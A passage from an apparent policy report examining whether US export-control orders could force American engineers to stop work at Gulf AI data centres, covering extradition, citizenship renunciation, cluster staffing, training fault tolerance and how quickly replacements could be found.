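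He has been in prison ever since. A magistrate found him eligible for extradition in May 2024, the attorney-general ordered his surrender that December, and he lost a court challenge in April 2026. On 4 December 2026, a new legal challenge stopped the extradition after officials had taken him to Sydney airport, according to Noovo Info's *L’Australie bloque l’extradition d’un ancien Marine vers les États-Unis* (2026). The Federal Court barred the government from handing him over before 5 p.m. on 11 December. He now argues that Australia missed a 60-day legal deadline for removing him.

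Duggan has spent more than four years in custody without a conviction, over work he allegedly finished a decade before his arrest. An engineer who feels safe in Abu Dhabi could still face arrest on holiday in a country that has an extradition treaty with the United States. She might not know she was at risk, because prosecutors can keep an indictment secret until she travels.

An extradition request would still have to satisfy the "dual criminality" rule in most extradition treaties, under which both countries must treat the conduct as a crime. In Duggan's case, the United States relied partly on Australian offences that took effect in 2018, well after the alleged training. He argued that the conduct had to be a crime in Australia when it happened. In *Duggan v Attorney General of Australia*, Federal Court judge James Stellios (2026) disagreed, finding that the test under Australian law is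 whether the conduct would have been a crime there when the extradition request arrived.

Few countries are likely to make it a crime to maintain a commercial AI cluster in a friendly state, so the dual criminality rule would protect most engineers for now. But if Australia later passed such a law, it might be able to extradite someone for work done before then. The treaty also gives Australia some discretion over acts committed outside the United States, which would include nearly all work at a Gulf cluster.

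### The ban on selling services to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Treasury announced its first ban on services to Russia on 8 May. It covered accounting and consulting and took effect on 7 June. Later bans covered fields such as architecture, engineering and oil services. Exemptions included services to American-owned Russian subsidiaries.

The accounting networks Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC all announced in March 2022 that they would leave Russia, where they had roughly 15,000 people. This was two months before the Treasury's first ban. Most of their Russian partners carried on in independent firms under new names. EY's practice became B1, and PwC's became Trust Technologies. Former McKinsey partners in Moscow set up a consultancy called Yakov & Partners.

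The companies' exit was quick and fairly complete, but public anger at the invasion explains much of it, and Britain and the EU also imposed bans. An American company at an Emirati cluster would feel no such pressure. It would probably lobby against a stop-work order and ask for a licence to stay, but it would obey if it lost.

The Russian accounting firms kept their staff and many of their clients but lost their brands and access to their networks' international colleagues and methods. If an American partner left, a Gulf operator would similarly keep its building and local employees but, unlike an accounting firm, might lose engineers whose skills are rare in the host state. Most of the people who stayed on in Russia were Russians whom the bans did not cover, so the episode is weak evidence of whether individual Americans would disobey.

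### Giving up citizenship or a green card

An American who wanted to stay at the cluster lawfully could stop being a US person by renouncing her citizenship, which requires signing an oath before a US consular officer in a foreign country. Getting an appointment can take weeks at some consulates and more than a year at others. The State Department must then approve a certificate of loss of nationality, which may take months, although the loss counts from the date of the oath. If BIS gave five days' notice, as it did in 2022, she would almost certainly have to stop work while she waited.

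She would also need another passport. The United States lets people renounce their citizenship even if that leaves them stateless, but a stateless engineer might be unable to travel or renew her residence permit.

Renouncing citizenship can be expensive for people who have made a lot of money from AI. The United States charges an exit tax on those with a net worth of at least $2 million, and on some others. It treats most of their assets as if they had sold them the day before they renounced, and taxes the gain above an exemption ($890,000 in 2025). An engineer with $5 million of untaxed gains on shares in an AI company could owe about $1 million, even if she could not sell the shares.

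An American who renounced her citizenship would remain liable for anything unlawful she had done as a citizen. Gericke stopped being a US citizen in February 2017, about a year after he joined DarkMatter, and he still had to settle in 2021. The government generally has five years to bring charges under ECRA, and since 2024 it has had ten under IEEPA.

The date on which someone's US citizenship ended can be disputed. Duggan says he renounced his in 2012 and was no longer American at the time of two of the alleged offences, according to the South China Morning Post. The Isaac Brock Society (2025), a campaign site for Americans abroad, asks whether he lost his US citizenship by becoming Australian that year. Under US law, taking another nationality ends US citizenship only if the person intends to give it up. An American engineer who accepted an Emirati passport and did nothing else would still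 be a US person.

Green-card holders can stop being US persons more easily than citizens can. They can give up permanent residence by filing a form, without an oath or an interview, and they already have another nationality. An Indian engineer in Abu Dhabi who did this would no longer be a US person as long as she stayed out of the United States. She would give up her right to live there, which many foreign engineers spend years trying to get. If she had held the card in at least eight of the past 15 years, she could also owe the exit tax.

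### Carrying on without telling anyone

Some Americans might keep working, and BIS might not find out, especially if they worked on site for a local company and no American firm could see the system's logs. American citizens abroad must still file US tax returns, and those who claim the tax exclusion for foreign earnings have to name their employer. But federal law restricts what the IRS can share with other agencies, so BIS could not simply ask for a list of Americans at G42. It would more likely learn of them from former colleagues, social media or the operator's American suppliers.

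Age and plans would probably affect whether Americans abroad obeyed more than the size of the fine would. A 28-year-old who hopes to join OpenAI or Anthropic has an American career to lose. An older engineer with a second passport, a house in Dubai and no close family in the United States might reasonably expect never to be prosecuted.

### What a host state could do

Gulf governments already use several of the tools they would need to keep American staff, but to attract talent. The UAE has offered long-term "golden visas" since 2019, and the ten-year version does not depend on a particular job. Since January 2021 it has also allowed officials to nominate scientists, engineers and other specialists for citizenship without requiring them to give up their old nationality. Saudi Arabia has naturalised foreign scientists and executives too. These schemes would give an American somewhere to stay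 if going home became risky, and a second passport if she decided to renounce her US citizenship.

DarkMatter recruited Americans by offering higher pay. A host state could also promise to cover an employee's fines and legal costs. American prosecutors anticipated this in the Raven settlement, which bars the three men from letting the UAE government or its contractors pay their penalties without permission.

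Employment law could slow a departure. The UAE's main labour law requires 30 to 90 days' notice, and an employee who leaves sooner may owe her employer the pay for the rest of that period. If BIS told an engineer to stop in five days, she could breach her contract by obeying. A month or two of salary would be little to pay to avoid prosecution, though, and a sympathetic employer could put her on leave.

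Some governments have passed laws against obeying foreign sanctions. An EU regulation of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Total and other large companies still left Iran in 2018, because they cared more about the American market. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese parties sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. Chinese authorities don't seem to have used it to keep American engineers in chip fabs the following year.

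No Gulf monarchy appears to have a comparable law against complying with US export controls. If one passed such a law, an American employee there could face a penalty whichever government she obeyed. American companies would face the same conflict and might not send staff there.

The harshest step a host government could take is to ban American engineers from leaving. China has barred some foreigners from leaving, including a US-based Wells Fargo banker in 2025, and Gulf states impose travel bans on people with unpaid debts or criminal cases against them. There is no known case of a Gulf government using a ban to keep an engineer from obeying Washington. One could, but the ban would only keep her in the country, not make her work. The operator would also have to decide whether to trust a resentful employee with access to its most valuable machines, and other foreign staff might leave before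 they were barred too.

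## What work at an offshore cluster depends on Americans, and how soon would it stop?

If the Americans at a Gulf cluster obeyed an order to stop work, the power and cooling would probably stay on. How soon training stopped would depend mostly on whether an American company also withdrew. A host-state company that lost a few American engineers could probably keep a training run going for days or weeks, with growing delays. A cluster run by an American company could stop within hours, because the company controls the accounts and the software. A host state could keep using a finished model for months if it had its own copy and could log in to the machines.

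### The jobs at a cluster

Several companies usually share the work at a large cluster, and many of their staff never need to visit it.

| Layer | What the staff do | On site? | Usual employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Run substations, generators, pumps and chillers | Yes, day and night | Building operator and contractors |
| Hardware repair | Replace failed servers, chips and cables | Yes | Cluster operator, server maker or contractor |
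| Network and storage | Set up switches, trace slow links, keep data available | Partly | Cluster operator and equipment makers |
| Cluster software | Assign machines to jobs, watch for faults, restart jobs | No | Cloud company or cluster operator |
| Training run | Follow the model's progress, find faults, correct code | No | AI developer |
| Research decisions | Choose the data, the model's design and changes during the run | No | AI developer |
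| Security | Guard the site, manage accounts, look for intruders | Guards only | All of the companies involved |
| Vendor support | Supply updates and parts, solve faults the customer cannot | Occasional visits | Nvidia, Cisco, storage and cooling companies |

Americans probably hold few of the jobs that must be done on site, since Gulf employers already recruit electricians, mechanics and guards from many countries, especially in South Asia. Americans matter more in jobs that can be done remotely, because most of the leading AI developers, cloud companies and chip designers are American. Counting the Americans on the Abu Dhabi campus would therefore miss much of the dependence. An order to US persons would also cover an American engineer who fixes the cluster's software from Seattle.

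The number of specialists a training run needs depends on how new the work is. In OpenAI's April 2025 discussion of training GPT-4.5, one of its researchers estimated that five to ten people could now retrain the older GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds. Losing a handful of experienced people could therefore severely disrupt a small team repeating known work. A frontier project has more people but also more unsolved problems.

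Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) shows how closely the layers can depend on each other. Lablup, a South Korean software company, helped run a cluster of 504 Nvidia chips in late 2025. SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the software that assigned machines to jobs, Nvidia supported the hardware and VAST Data supported the storage.

When the five companies first ran a job on 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. Each company's own measurements looked normal. The companies compared them and found that the servers were requesting the data in small, scattered pieces, which overwhelmed the storage system. After they changed the files and the storage settings, loading took less than eight minutes. Nvidia and VAST Data are American companies, and if they had withdrawn that week, the Koreans might have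 needed much longer to find the cause.

### Who owns and runs the Gulf sites

G42 leads Stargate UAE, and its partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. They announced in May 2025 that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, so an order to US persons would affect the companies that run the computing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) also describes G42 as leading a consortium with American partners for the wider campus.

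Two buildings totalling 200 megawatts of capacity were complete by 8 December 2026 (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026). After a building is finished, engineers still have to install and test the machines before anyone can train a model there.

The later phases may be more scattered. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Emirati officials have since considered spreading the rest of the campus across the country, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Each site would need its own guards and repair technicians, but the same remote engineers could run all of them. Spreading out the campus would therefore create many local jobs without necessarily making it less dependent on Americans.

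Microsoft has run cloud data centres in Dubai and Abu Dhabi since 2019. It plans to spend at least $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030, according to Warner's *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (2026). Microsoft runs its own cloud service but does not own every building that houses it. In November 2025 it and G42 announced another 200 megawatts of capacity through Khazna, G42's data-centre affiliate. If Microsoft left a Khazna site, Khazna's staff could keep the pumps running but might be unable to log in to the servers.

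In Saudi Arabia the main company is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025 and owns. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*, reports that it aims for 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. Much of this did not exist in late 2026:

- At Oxagon, on the Red Sea, Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun building 100 megawatts, which they expect to be available in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
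- In Riyadh, Humain was still seeking a contractor for another 100 megawatts in October, as MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) shows.
- Humain also plans to add up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia machines, about 27,000 chips, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

An unnamed American customer will take 50 of those 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If an order forced that customer to leave, more than half of the new capacity would lose its user, even if every machine still worked.

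Humain has a closer partnership with Elon Musk's xAI, an American AI developer. The two companies agreed to design, build and operate data centres together, according to Startup Scene's *xAI & Humain to Build Large-Scale GPU Data Centre Network in KSA*. The largest would have a capacity of 500 megawatts, but Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) put the first phase at 50 megawatts.

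There appear to be no public figures on the nationality of the people who run Stargate UAE or Humain's sites, or on how many people work at Stargate UAE, so outsiders can't tell what share of the work Americans do there. That share could change soon, because G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Hancock. An American owner would probably bring in more of its own managers and software.

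### How much attention a large run needs

Training normally requires thousands of chips to work in step, so one failed chip can halt all of them. The software periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and after a failure the run resumes from the last one. Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint about every two and a quarter hours during the main part of its run.

Companies used to do much of the recovery from hardware failures by hand. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model on about 1,000 chips in 2021 and 2022, these failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Dealing with failures took 56 per cent of the training time, according to an overview cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026).

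Meta had automated most of this work by the time it trained Llama 3. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), that run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours, but the chips did useful work more than 90 per cent of the time. Meta reported in 2024 that only three of the interruptions required significant manual work.

More recent runs are larger, and the best operators lose even less time at moderate sizes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta job on about 32,000 chips that did useful work 95 to 97 per cent of the time. It was interrupted 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers, or about nine times a day in total if each server holds eight chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese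 owner of TikTok, achieved up to 97 per cent in a three-month job on 9,600 chips.

Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, roughly the number of Nvidia B200s that Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts could power. Restarting the whole job took 10 minutes, so the cluster would have done useful work only 44 per cent of the time. Meta's engineers raised this to 80 per cent by restarting only the affected group of servers while the others continued. A company that lost the people who build such recovery systems could still use its existing one but might struggle to adapt it to a larger cluster.

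Automatic restarts do not repair broken machines. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large ByteDance jobs. In a study of 256 chips, the figure was 73 per cent. For most hardware failures that a restart does not fix, the software needs a spare server to switch to, and somebody eventually has to repair the old one.

People still spend time investigating the hardest faults. A chip can make arithmetic mistakes without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In Meta's 32,000-chip job, this and similar numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, about 5.5 per cent of the total. Meta traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days.

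Engineers also stop runs on purpose to change the code or the data. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 of these manual restarts on ByteDance's systems over three months, 17 per cent of all recorded incidents. One job on 1,000 chips consisted of 28 separate runs in 10 days. Some of the stops were failures, but others came from engineers making the training faster or changing its method. Software can keep a run going on its existing plan without these engineers, but the run would miss the improvements they would have made.

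Meta and ByteDance have unusually good recovery systems. On the smaller Korean cluster, people carried out 17 of the 21 recoveries that Lablup analysed. Those took a median of 3.3 hours, against 1.9 hours for the four automatic ones, and the longest took 53 hours. Delays were worst at night and at weekends. In one case the software retried 30 times in a row without fixing the problem. A Gulf operator with a system like the Korean one would notice missing engineers much sooner than Meta would.

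### A timeline of a sudden withdrawal

No American company is known to have abruptly left a frontier AI cluster abroad, so every step in this table is an inference. The table assumes that nobody has replaced the people who left.

| Time since withdrawal | Individual Americans leave a host-run cluster | A US company withdraws staff, remote access and software support |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | Training continues, with automatic restarts | The company ends its jobs and closes accounts, so training stops |
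| First day | Difficult faults take longer to solve | Power and cooling continue, but most chips are idle |
| First week | Delays accumulate and planned changes wait | The host tries to take control of the machines |
| First quarter | The run finishes late, produces a weaker model or fails | The host restarts part of the cluster, while broken parts accumulate |

#### Individuals leave a host-run cluster

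Suppose a Gulf company is training its own model on 100,000 chips, and its American engineers all leave on the same afternoon. The run does not depend on their laptops or passwords, and their colleagues still have full access. At Meta's estimated rate, the cluster would have about 80 failures in the first 24 hours. If the same 5.5 per cent of these were numerical errors, around four would need investigation. A few bad servers might cause all four, and the remaining staff might quickly solve the problem by removing those servers.

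The result would be worse if one of the Americans was the only person who understood a critical part of the system. After the order took effect, she could not lawfully answer questions, even by phone. Her colleagues would have her code and notes, but they might not explain why she had rejected other solutions. A good operator would make sure at least two people understood each part, especially if it had seen the US government order Americans to stop work elsewhere.

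By the end of the week, losing the Americans who made research decisions might matter more than losing those who made repairs. The model's progress might slow for reasons that no alarm detects, and a less experienced team might not know whether to wait, change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint. A wrong choice can waste weeks of computing. But if the Americans had mainly done routine work, the training run might finish with little delay.

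Washington could cause this milder outcome only with a narrow order. A ban on all US-person support for the cluster would also cover Nvidia, Cisco and Oracle, which are US persons. The host company would then lose vendor support as well as its US-person employees, even if no American company operated the cluster.

#### A US company withdraws everything

At Stargate UAE, a general order would apply to OpenAI and Oracle themselves. If OpenAI was training a model there, it would probably save a checkpoint, copy it to the United States and end the job. This could take minutes or hours, depending on file size and connection speed. OpenAI could then continue the run elsewhere if it had enough free chips. Amazon similarly moved customers' work to other regions after the March attacks, according to Hancock. The UAE would have an idle cluster and no copy of the unfinished model.

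Local staff would also need to take control of the machines. They could enter the building, but they might lack the administrators' passwords and the settings for tens of thousands of network connections. They could wipe the servers and install free cluster software, and most of Nvidia's basic software would keep working without Nvidia's help. Rebuilding a system this size would still probably take weeks, and longer if the departing company had locked the servers' firmware, the built-in software that starts them.

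Expired licences could cause further delays. On Lablup's cluster, staff replaced some hardware but did not renew the GPU licences, so the servers could not rejoin the training job for hours. The companies fixed this by changing the type of licence. A host company in a dispute with the US government might not get a new licence from an American supplier.

Broken hardware would accumulate more slowly. *ReviveMoE* reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month on its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If those rates apply to servers and nobody repairs any, about 6 to 14 per cent would be down after three months. The operator could train on the remaining machines, but it would have to reorganise the job once it ran out of spare servers. Foreign technicians could slow the decline by installing any spare parts already on site.

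#### A new cluster is more vulnerable

A withdrawal would do more damage while engineers were still bringing the cluster into service. Many problems appear only when all the machines work together, and the supplier's engineers may be the only people who have seen them before. The Korean team had to deal with software that did not yet support its new B200 chips. When the team expanded from 16 servers to 60, its measured training speed fell by 22 per cent, and it had to tune the system repeatedly to recover the loss.

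Stargate UAE's first two buildings have only just reached this stage, and Humain's largest sites are years from it. An order in 2027 might therefore prevent a Gulf cluster from ever working properly, while one in 2029 might only slow it down. Chinese chip factories that were still installing production lines in 2022 were probably in a similar position.

### Starting a new model and using a finished one

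The operator of a finished model can run many copies to answer users' requests, each on its own small group of servers. If a server fails, one copy stops and the others continue, so a cluster that had lost 14 per cent of its machines could still answer most of the requests it handled before. It would need staff to restart copies, fix security holes and look after the buildings, but nobody would have to decide how to continue a training run.

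Who has the weights therefore matters more than who maintains the chips. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi that include public-sector uses of AI. If government offices reach OpenAI's models through accounts that OpenAI controls, the company could cut them off within minutes, even if the models run on chips in Abu Dhabi. An order that covered only training would not require OpenAI to cut off that access.

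A host state with its own copy of the weights would be in a much stronger position. It could run the model on any suitable machines it controlled, including ones at another site, and American engineers could not disable the model by leaving. The model would gradually fall behind newer ones but could stay useful for years in ordinary office work.

To keep a host state from having its own frontier model, the US government would have to act before training finished. Once a Gulf company had the final weights and a few people who could run them, withdrawing Americans would mainly delay the next model.

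## Could local staff, third-country engineers or AI agents replace them?

A Gulf operator could probably replace Americans in facility work and hardware repair within weeks. It would need many months to replace people who can train a model across tens of thousands of chips, because few people outside American and Chinese companies have done it. AI agents could already take over much of the software work, and the best freely downloadable ones are a few months behind the best that American companies sell. This assumes that no departing American company has locked the operator out of the machines.

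### What Gulf organisations have trained

| Organisation | Model | Parameters | Known scale of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-180B (2023) | 180 billion | Up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-H1R (2026) | 7 billion | 256 H100 chips, for fine-tuning |
| MBZUAI | K2-V2 (2025) | 70 billion | About 3,200 H200 chips |
| MBZUAI | K2 Horizon (2026) | Up to 375 billion | Six models |
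| Humain | ALLaM 34B (2025) | 34 billion | More than 500 billion Arabic tokens |
| Humain, with China's MiniMax | humain-m3 (2026) | 428 billion | More than a trillion Arabic tokens |

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, has the longest record. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes Falcon-180B, the largest model in the series, which was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of words). TII rented the computers from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Amazon describes the Falcon models as "trained on AWS infrastructure". TII's researchers therefore learned to train a large model while Amazon maintained the machines.

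TII has since concentrated on small models. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and the vision model that TII (2026) announced in May has only 600 million. Najwa Aaraj, the institute's chief executive, explained the choice in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*: "Our approach is about architectural innovation, not just bigger models." This approach is sensible for a research institute, but it means that TII's experience of very large training runs is about three years old. TII has also lost some of that experience, since Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, who co-wrote the Falcon paper, founded their own company in 2023.

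The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, now has the strongest local team. Its Institute of Foundation Models trained K2-V2 from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that each training step used 1,200 text sequences and each group of eight chips handled three, which implies about 3,200 chips. The whole training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a sixteenth of 10^26, the scale of a frontier run.

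The team also wrote its own recovery software, which detects faulty hardware, returns to the last good checkpoint and restarts the job. A larger cluster needs these skills, but the team has used them on an easier problem. At the per-chip failure rate implied by Meta's estimate for 100,000 chips, a cluster of 3,200 would fail only about once every nine hours.

In September 2026 the institute released K2 Horizon, whose largest model has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time. MBZUAI (2026) published the weights, code, training data and methods, so a new employee anywhere can study how the team built it.

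Part of MBZUAI's team works outside the UAE, however. The institute has offices in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley, and Middle East AI News describes the Silicon Valley office as its anchor. An order would cover everyone who works there, including Hector Liu, who directs the laboratory and was one of the two leaders of K2-V2. The institute could move its foreign staff to Abu Dhabi or Paris, but those with green cards would still be covered unless they gave up their cards.

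G42 has usually worked with partners. It released the reasoning model K2 Think V2 jointly with MBZUAI's institute and Cerebras, an American chip company, according to MBZUAI (2026). G42 and Cerebras earlier trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, on a supercomputer in California. There appear to be no public figures on how many G42 employees could run a large training job without Cerebras or another American partner.

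Forty researchers with doctorates built Humain's ALLaM model inside Saudi Arabia, according to Ismail (2025) in *Humain to launch ALLaM, 1st fully locally-built Arabic AI Model*. Humain says the 34-billion-parameter version builds on earlier models from the Saudi data authority, and that more than 600 subject experts helped refine it. Some models in the ALLaM family started from other developers' open weights, according to *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview*, which saves most of the work of training.

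Humain commissioned a much larger model, humain-m3, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). The model builds on MiniMax's M3. Middle East AI News (2026) reports that humain-m3 had the highest average score of the leading models tested on seven Arabic benchmarks. Humain got a good model quickly, but its staff probably learned less than if they had trained it themselves.

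King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), near Jeddah, has about 2,800 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips in its Shaheen III supercomputer. Its staff know how to keep a large scientific machine running, but the university's best-known language models, called AceGPT, are small. KAUST developed them with Chinese partners by adapting the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2.

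Gulf organisations could therefore staff a cluster of a few thousand chips mostly by themselves, but none has publicly shown that it can train on tens of thousands. New courses may produce some good technicians, but they will not close that gap soon, because people learn to run a frontier cluster mainly by working on one. *Humain targets Saudi Arabia's AI skills gap with hands-on training* (Alhamawi, 2026) describes an academy for managers, office workers, technical staff and students, and MBZUAI is training 80,000 Emirati federal employees to use AI agents.

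### Engineers from other countries

The United States has more AI workers than any other country, but many of them are foreign. BCG (2025), a consultancy, counted 488,000 in 2025 and estimated that 32,000 more foreign AI workers had arrived than left over three years. It found that leading technology companies depended on foreigners more than the country as a whole did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the United States is now attracting new AI talent at its lowest rate in over a decade. That should help Gulf employers compete for people who would once have gone to California.

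China educates a large share of top AI researchers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* reports that 38 per cent of 4,622 researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2024 had a first degree from China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. It is unclear who now compiles the tracker, so the 2024 figure is only a rough guide.

Foreigners who have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would be the most useful recruits, but most have stayed in America. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, followed up 100 leading researchers from China who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions. After so many years, many probably hold green cards or US citizenship, so an order would cover them even if they worked in Abu Dhabi.

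An operator would do better to recruit from the same companies' foreign offices. Google DeepMind is based in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic employ researchers there and in Zurich. A British engineer who helped train Gemini in London would not normally be a US person. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, according to Stanford HAI, but both are small, and their best people already have good jobs.

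Europe and Canada also have their own developers. France's Mistral trained its Large 3 model on about 3,000 H200 chips in 2025, which is close to MBZUAI's scale. Canada's Cohere may soon train at a much larger scale. Humain will set aside at least 50 megawatts for Cohere's next models, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. At two kilowatts per chip, that would power about 25,000 B200s. If Cohere trains on all of them at once, a mostly non-American team will have learned to run a frontier-scale job in Saudi Arabia.

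Indian engineers are the easiest to recruit in large numbers. Many already live in the Gulf, and Indian companies run data centres and cloud software for customers worldwide. They could fill posts in hardware repair, networks, storage and routine cluster software. Indian AI developers have trained much smaller models than American and Chinese developers have, so the few Indian engineers with frontier experience mostly got it abroad.

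Chinese engineers are the largest group outside American companies who have run jobs on around 10,000 chips or more. They need no American permission to take a job in Riyadh, but an operator might need a licence to show them controlled American technology, even in Saudi Arabia. Hiring them would also give Washington a reason to cut off the operator's supply of chips. Beijing might object too. In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly held some of its researchers' passports to keep them from travelling.

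Humain's deal with MiniMax suggests that Saudi Arabia will accept some of this risk. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the country as deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing major American partnerships. If the US government ordered the Americans to leave, Saudi Arabia would have less reason to limit its ties with China.

### Jobs that are quick to fill, and jobs that are not

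No one has published data on how long it takes to replace staff at a frontier cluster. The times below are rough estimates for a well-funded Gulf employer that can arrange visas quickly.

| Work | Likely replacements | Time to find and settle in a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Local and South Asian technicians, building contractors | Days to weeks |
| Replacing servers, chips and cables | Technicians from other data centres | Weeks |
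| Network and storage | Engineers from telecoms and cloud companies | One to three months |
| Cluster software | Engineers from MBZUAI, KAUST, European or Asian cloud companies | Two to six months |
| Training across tens of thousands of chips | Former staff of leading American or Chinese developers | Six months to more than a year |
| Leading the research | A few dozen people worldwide, most of them well paid already | Perhaps never |

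For the first jobs, most of what a technician knows is useful at any large site. She learns the local layout, follows the manufacturer's manual and can swap a faulty server in her first week. The main risk is running out of spare parts.

Experience with very large training runs is scarcer because few companies have had enough chips for them. An engineer who has worked only with 3,000 chips may not have seen the faults that appear at 50,000, such as a few slow network links that hold up the whole job. Published papers describe many of these problems, and MBZUAI's open code would help, but companies keep much of what they learn secret. An engineer who moves from OpenAI to the Gulf also can't take its code or trade secrets without risking a lawsuit.

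In small teams, a few people probably hold much of the critical knowledge. *K2-V2* names 23 core contributors, of whom eight worked on training and infrastructure. Five of those eight also helped prepare the training data. *Falcon-H1R* has ten authors. Author lists don't show who was indispensable, but when two or three people leave a team of eight, few remain who can take over their work.

Small teams are also easier to rebuild. If eight people can train a good model, a sovereign wealth fund could offer eight experienced non-Americans millions of dollars a year each, and their pay would be a tiny fraction of what the chips cost. A Gulf state would need only a few people with the right experience, but it would need them all at about the same time, and they would have to be willing to join a project that Washington had just tried to stop.

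### How long the gap would last

The disruption from losing American staff depends heavily on their share of the workforce. Suppose 300 specialists run a cluster and train a model on it, and 40 per cent of them are US persons. An order removes all 120 on one day. Colleagues take over half of the vacant posts at once, and the operator needs six months to fill the other 60 at ten a month.

| US persons among the 300 | Posts vacated | Covered at once | Left open | Time to fill them |
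|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 30 | 15 | 15 | Six weeks |
| 40 per cent | 120 | 60 | 60 | Six months |
| 70 per cent | 210 | 105 | 105 | Ten and a half months |

The assumption that colleagues can cover half the vacancies is reasonable in the first two rows but not in the third. With 10 per cent gone, 270 people remain to cover 15 posts, or one extra job for every 18 people. With 40 per cent gone, one person in three takes on a second job. With 70 per cent gone, only 90 people remain to cover 105 posts, so each would need to do more than two jobs, including their own.

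If at most one person in three can take on an extra job, the 90 who remain would cover 30 posts. The operator would have to fill the other 180, which would take 18 months at the same rate. On that assumption, a team with 10 per cent Americans would have no open posts. The damage therefore grows faster than the share of Americans, and an operator would gain a lot by cutting that share from 70 to 40 per cent before any order came.

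Ten hires a month is a guess. A Gulf company could hire technicians much faster but might find only one suitable training engineer a month. Many European employees must give up to three months' notice, so the first European hires might not arrive until the second quarter. New staff also need time to learn the system.

#### One person nobody can replace

The example treats all 300 posts as equal. Suppose instead that one of the 120 Americans is the only person who understands the cluster's recovery software, and that someone else would need a year to learn or rewrite it. After six months the operator has filled the other 299 posts but still cannot reliably run a job across the whole cluster. Full recovery takes a year because it depends on the slowest replacement.

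The same thing can happen in a team with few Americans if one of them holds a critical role. Suppose there are five such roles, each held by one person who is as likely to be a US person as anyone else on the team. The chance of losing at least one of the five people is then one minus the chance that all five stay. The last column assumes instead that two people can do each job, so the operator loses a role only if both are US persons.

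| US persons on the team | Chance of losing a critical role, one person in each | Chance with two people in each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 41 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 92 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 70 per cent | Nearly 100 per cent | 97 per cent |

Americans probably hold more of the senior technical roles than their share of the team would suggest, because so much frontier experience comes from American companies. That would make the real risks higher. An operator could lower them by making sure at least one of the two people in each role was not a US person. This would cost only a handful of extra salaries and protect the cluster more than replacing dozens of American technicians would.

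### AI agents as substitutes

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs, reading the results and trying again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, succeeding half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

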